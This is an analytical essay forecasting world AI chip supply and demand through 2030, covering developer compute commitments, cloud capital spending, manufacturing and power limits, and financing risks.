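| Token growth per year | Development growth per year | Inference, end of 2028 (million H100e) | Development | Total needed |
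|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3× | 2× | 81 | 64 | 145 |
| 4.6× | 2.5× | 157 | 100 | 257 |
| 10× | 3× | 741 | 144 | 885 |

If spending grows 70 percent a year, 274 million H100e will be running at the end of 2028 if installation takes one quarter, or 217 million if it takes two. The middle case needs 257 million, so supply would be sufficient only with the shorter installation time. If spending grows 30 percent a year, the range is 170 to 204 million, which is too few for the middle case but more than enough for the low one.

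In the high case the world would need over three times as many chips as it could have, so prices would rise and people would use fewer tokens or smaller models. The 885 million is therefore the number of chips people would want at today's prices, which is more than will be installed by 2028.

### When the largest buyers run out of room

The leading developers can outgrow the world's stock of chips only until they use most of it. If a developer's fleet grows by a factor g each year and the world's by a factor w, the time it takes to go from one share to another is:

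years = ln(final share ÷ starting share) ÷ ln(g ÷ w)

Epoch AI's illustration uses growth rates of 4× a year for OpenAI and Anthropic and 3× a year for the world. At those rates, the two developers' combined share of the total rises by a third each year. Starting from 20 percent, it reaches 40 percent after 2.4 years and 80 percent after 4.8.

On newer figures, the two developers have less time before they run out of room to grow. The world's stock of chips can't keep tripling, and if both developers quadruple their capacity in 2026, they will together have 28 to 36 percent of the running chips by the end of that year. If they kept quadrupling each year while the world's stock grew 2.5× a year, their share would reach 80 percent between autumn 2028 and spring 2029. That room would run out even sooner if Google, Meta and SpaceXAI grew as quickly.

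After that, either the two companies' growth slows to the world's rate or total production speeds up. Epoch AI thinks the speedup would be feasible only if AI began to accelerate economic growth dramatically. Even without that, it doesn't expect progress to stop, because chips would keep improving and developers could keep training new models with the compute they had.

OpenAI already seems to be planning for slower growth. It expects its data center capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI calculates that if this means 12 gigawatts, OpenAI's capacity will grow about 2.5× a year from the end of 2025, down from 3× a year until then.

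### What OpenAI and Anthropic plan to spend

In a July 2026 presentation, OpenAI projected that it would spend about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure from 2026 through 2030, the Financial Times reported. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, compares this with the figure of about $600 billion that OpenAI gave investors in February. The July figure is 43 percent higher, but some of the increase may come from a wider definition, since the February figure covered "compute" and the July one covered "computing power and infrastructure".

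The $856 billion total is less extreme than it looks. If OpenAI spends $50 billion on compute in 2026, as its president testified, its spending has to grow about 64 percent a year to add up to that total, and would reach about $365 billion in 2030. If the compute it gets per dollar grows 49 percent a year, the same rate as for chips, OpenAI would buy 2.4 to 2.5 times as much compute each year as the year before. That is about the rate at which the world's supply is growing and well below the 4× of recent years.

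The plan depends on revenue growing roughly 77 percent a year, from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. OpenAI expects to spend $278 billion more cash than it takes in over that period, and partners will finance much of the construction.

Anthropic's commitments are harder to determine because newspapers and analysts drew very different totals from the same filing. In *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Forlini (2026) added $417 billion of agreements to an estimated $125 to $150 billion of later computing capacity. Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, or as much as $750 billion with chip leases. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) estimated the commitments at roughly $800 billion.

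Most of the differences come from which agreements each total includes. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) separates the filing's main components:

| Component of the October filing | Amount ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Fixed or minimum purchases, as of June 30 | 265.6 |
| Leases signed but not yet started, as of June 30 | 321.4 |
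| Agreements made or changed after June 30 | about 245 |
| Estimated TPU compute for 2028 to 2031, outside the commitments table | 125–150 |

The first three add up to $832 billion. The categories overlap, so the true total was lower, and Mowshowitz's $800 billion is a sensible reading. Forlini's total includes the estimate in the last row but leaves out a large part of the leases and newer agreements. She also dates the $417 billion to December 31, 2025, but that can't be right, because Anthropic's purchase commitments and unstarted leases totaled only about $105 billion on that date.

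Kahn's cloud figure is easier to trace. It includes $389.9 billion for four suppliers, which matches the sum of $114.5 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon, $44.9 billion for Microsoft and up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX.

Anthropic published its own total in November. The first amendment put its commitments at $895.4 billion, and the second raised the figure to $900.9 billion. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The article adds that the total excludes another $150 to $175 billion of compute without fixed prices. Including it would bring the sum to more than $1 trillion.

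Near-term payments are more useful for forecasting chip demand than the headline total. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year after September 2026, almost 80 percent more than its annualized compute spending in the third quarter. At $1.70 per H100e-hour, that would rent about 4.7 million H100e for the year. The real number could be well below that, because Anthropic pays more for short-term capacity and some of the money goes to buildings and power.

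These commitments may understate how much compute Anthropic will want. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, one it expects to exceed nine times out of ten, so it can still pay if demand is weak. According to the filing, Anthropic has also underestimated its compute needs before.

Adding these commitments to the capital spending of cloud companies would count many chips twice. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. Those companies will buy the chips out of their own budgets. Capital spending is therefore the better basis for a world total, while the commitments help show who will use the chips.

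### Capital spending in 2026 and 2027

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracks how their plans for the year changed:

| Company | 2026 plan in January ($ billion) | 2026 plan in October ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 |
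| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–740 |

EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same October total. Estimates that include more items or more companies are higher. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) reports a July estimate by the data company FactSet of nearly $800 billion, including finance leases and customer prepayments. TrendForce's $957 billion adds Oracle and four Chinese companies.

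For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase, but neither has given a number. 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies found an analysts' consensus of $1.04 trillion for the four companies. That is 42 percent above the midpoint of their 2026 plans. TrendForce expects its nine companies to spend over $1.5 trillion, an increase of 60 percent. Both forecasts imply growth below 70 percent.

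Spending growth also overstates the growth in chips when equipment prices rise. TrendForce expects higher component costs to raise the average price of a server rack in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). Prices may also have risen in 2026. TrendForce estimates that spending rose 106 percent, and if capacity added grew 2.5×, each dollar bought only about 21 percent more capacity than in 2025. The comparison is crude because capital spending includes buildings, which companies pay for well before they fill them with chips.

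If spending grows 42 to 60 percent in 2027 and performance per dollar improves 21 to 49 percent, chipmakers would sell 57 to 79 million H100e that year. The stock would then be 111 to 133 million at the end of 2027, below the 137 million that the trend implies.

### Memory, packaging and wafers

Companies can buy accelerators only as fast as factories can make them. Each accelerator needs processors cut from silicon wafers, stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging, which joins the two on a shared base with very dense wiring. A shortage of any one limits the number of finished chips.

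If all the capacity sold in 2026 consisted of GB200s, it would amount to about 13 million chips. Each has two large pieces of silicon, so if a wafer yields 60 usable pieces, the processors would take about 440,000 wafers. The shared base has to hold both pieces and all the memory, so perhaps only 16 fit on a wafer, and packaging would take over 800,000 wafers. These are rough estimates based on the size of the parts, but they show why packaging can run short even when a chipmaker has enough wafers for processors.

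The number of chips grows more slowly than capacity in H100e because each new generation is faster. If capacity additions grow 2.5× a year and new chips get 1.41× faster a year, as in the trend for training hardware, chipmakers have to produce about 1.8 times as many chips each year as the year before. Output in 2030 would then be about ten times that of 2026, so wafer and packaging factories would both have to expand by about as much unless chips shrink.

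A forecast that counts only H100e could miss a shortage of memory. A GB200 has about 74 GB of high-bandwidth memory per H100e. Rubin has 3.5 times the GB200's 4-bit arithmetic speed but only 1.5 times its memory, so if its 8-bit speed rises by the same factor, it has about 33 GB per H100e. Chipmakers could then increase capacity in H100e 6.25-fold between 2026 and 2028 with only 2.8 times as much memory. Because inference often depends on memory more than on arithmetic, those H100e would serve fewer users than the same number today.

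Rising component costs suggest that some parts are already scarce. But chip sales seem to have gone well past the limit Alderson expected memory to impose. Manufacturers expanded faster or used memory more sparingly than he assumed, which is some reason to doubt any fixed ceiling on chip production.

### Power and construction time

The chips sold in 2026 need about 27 gigawatts of IT power. On the 70 percent trend, those sold in 2027 would need about 53 gigawatts after a 30 percent gain in efficiency. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 percent to the IT power. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest known AI data center, holds 1.5 million H100e, and Meta's Hyperion should hold 3.7 million by January 2028. On the same trend, the chips sold in 2027 alone would fill about 22 data centers the size of Hyperion.

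Global Data Center Hub regards power as the main limit on Anthropic's expansion. Some of Anthropic's power and data center agreements run for 20 years, while its leases on Broadcom equipment run for five. It must pay under certain contracts even if it uses no capacity, and it bears fuel costs without a cap. Some of its planned sites will generate their own electricity from natural gas.

Long contracts are weaker evidence of scarcity than Global Data Center Hub suggests. A new gas plant lasts for decades, and lenders would want a buyer for its output even if power were plentiful. But Anthropic accepted uncapped fuel costs, which suggests that it had few better offers.

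Construction time is a firmer limit in the near term. Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about 2.1 years to build, so one begun in December 2026 would open around the start of 2029. Most of the large sites that will run chips in 2027 and 2028 must therefore already be under construction. If demand surges, companies can add smaller sites or fit denser racks into existing buildings, but they can't open many more large sites before 2029.

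Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity to it. Lower spending can therefore reflect short supply, and a forecaster would be wrong to read this cut as a sign of weak demand.

### The case for fewer chips

Revenue may not grow fast enough to pay for the trend. Google reports that about 65 percent of its technical investment goes to servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and the rest to data centers, which last 7 to 40. If the data centers last 20 years, each $1 trillion of capital spending adds about $126 billion a year in depreciation. The table applies this rate to everything the nine cloud companies would spend from 2026 to 2030.

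| Yearly growth in spending | Total spending, 2026 to 2030 | Yearly cost of that equipment by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4.8 trillion | $0.6 trillion |
| 30% | $8.7 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| 70% | $18 trillion | $2.3 trillion |

Generative AI was earning about $175 billion a year in mid-2026. Advertising and ordinary cloud services will pay for some of the equipment, but revenue must also cover electricity, staff and profit. Given OpenAI's target of $350 billion for 2030, the costs in the first row look affordable and those in the second look possible, but paying for the third would take several more companies of that size.

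Sales have so far grown fast enough to support the optimists. Nolan reports that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, but 47 percent a quarter still compounds to 4.7× a year. The risk comes from the length of the commitments, because Anthropic expects its growth rate to decline and will still owe money in the 2040s.

Faster efficiency gains could also reduce the number of chips needed. Meta expects to make its AI model Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. In the middle case for 2028, if tokens served per H100e grew 3× a year instead of 1.8×, the world would need about 156 million H100e instead of 257 million. This assumes token use grows as fast either way. Cheaper tokens have usually led people to use more of them, so the real saving would be smaller and could disappear.

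Financing looks like the more immediate constraint. The four largest spenders' free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. Amazon, Google and Meta each had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, so further growth will depend more on borrowing. Jefferies found that lenders were demanding more to hold corporate debt and to insure it against default. Its strategist Christopher Wood thinks spending may peak in 2026 or at least pause.

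Anthropic relies on other companies' credit as well as its own. Forkast reports that separate companies set up to buy its chips have borrowed $71 billion, and that Broadcom has guaranteed part of the chips' future value for roughly $30 billion of that debt. Anthropic proposed selling 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That would raise $56 to $63 billion before fees, less than the commitments due within a year. Anthropic also had $147 billion in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September, so it can pay its near-term bills, but it couldn't cover its commitments through 2030 without much more revenue.

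Wood's peak in 2026 looks too early, given the plans for 2027 and the number of sites under construction. A slowdown later in the decade is much more likely. If spending grew by zero to 30 percent a year after 2026, the stock would be roughly 450 to 950 million H100e at the end of 2030. This seems a better central range than the 2.2 billion that the trend implies.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

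Forecasts of total compute have been fairly accurate so far. In April 2025, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* estimated the world's stock at about 10 million H100e and expected it to grow 2.25× a year, reaching 100 million by December 2027. At that rate, the stock would be about 41 million at the end of 2026, near the top of the 33 to 42 million that should be running by then. If the trend since the forecast continues, 86 to 108 million would be running by the end of 2027, which is consistent with the original forecast.

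Spending forecasts have mostly been too low. The four largest companies raised their spending plans for 2026 by at least 12 percent between January and October, and TrendForce raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 50 to 60 percent. Epoch AI wrote in May that cloud companies were planning growth similar to the earlier rate of 70 percent, but their spending in the third quarter was up 84 percent. Computing capacity didn't exceed forecasts by as much as spending did, probably because part of the extra money paid for higher prices.

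By contrast, the projection for the largest training run was too high. GPT-6 Astra probably used only an eighth to a half of the compute projected from GPT-3. Developers had far more chips than in 2023 but used many of them to serve customers, run experiments and do reinforcement learning. A forecaster who derived total chip demand from the size of the largest run would have been right only if overestimating that run had offset underestimating the chips needed for other work.

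Company plans can change even faster than outside forecasts. In February, OpenAI presented its $600 billion target as a more moderate plan, but five months later its internal figure was 43 percent higher. A 2030 forecast that relies on one developer's plan should allow for changes at least that large in either direction.
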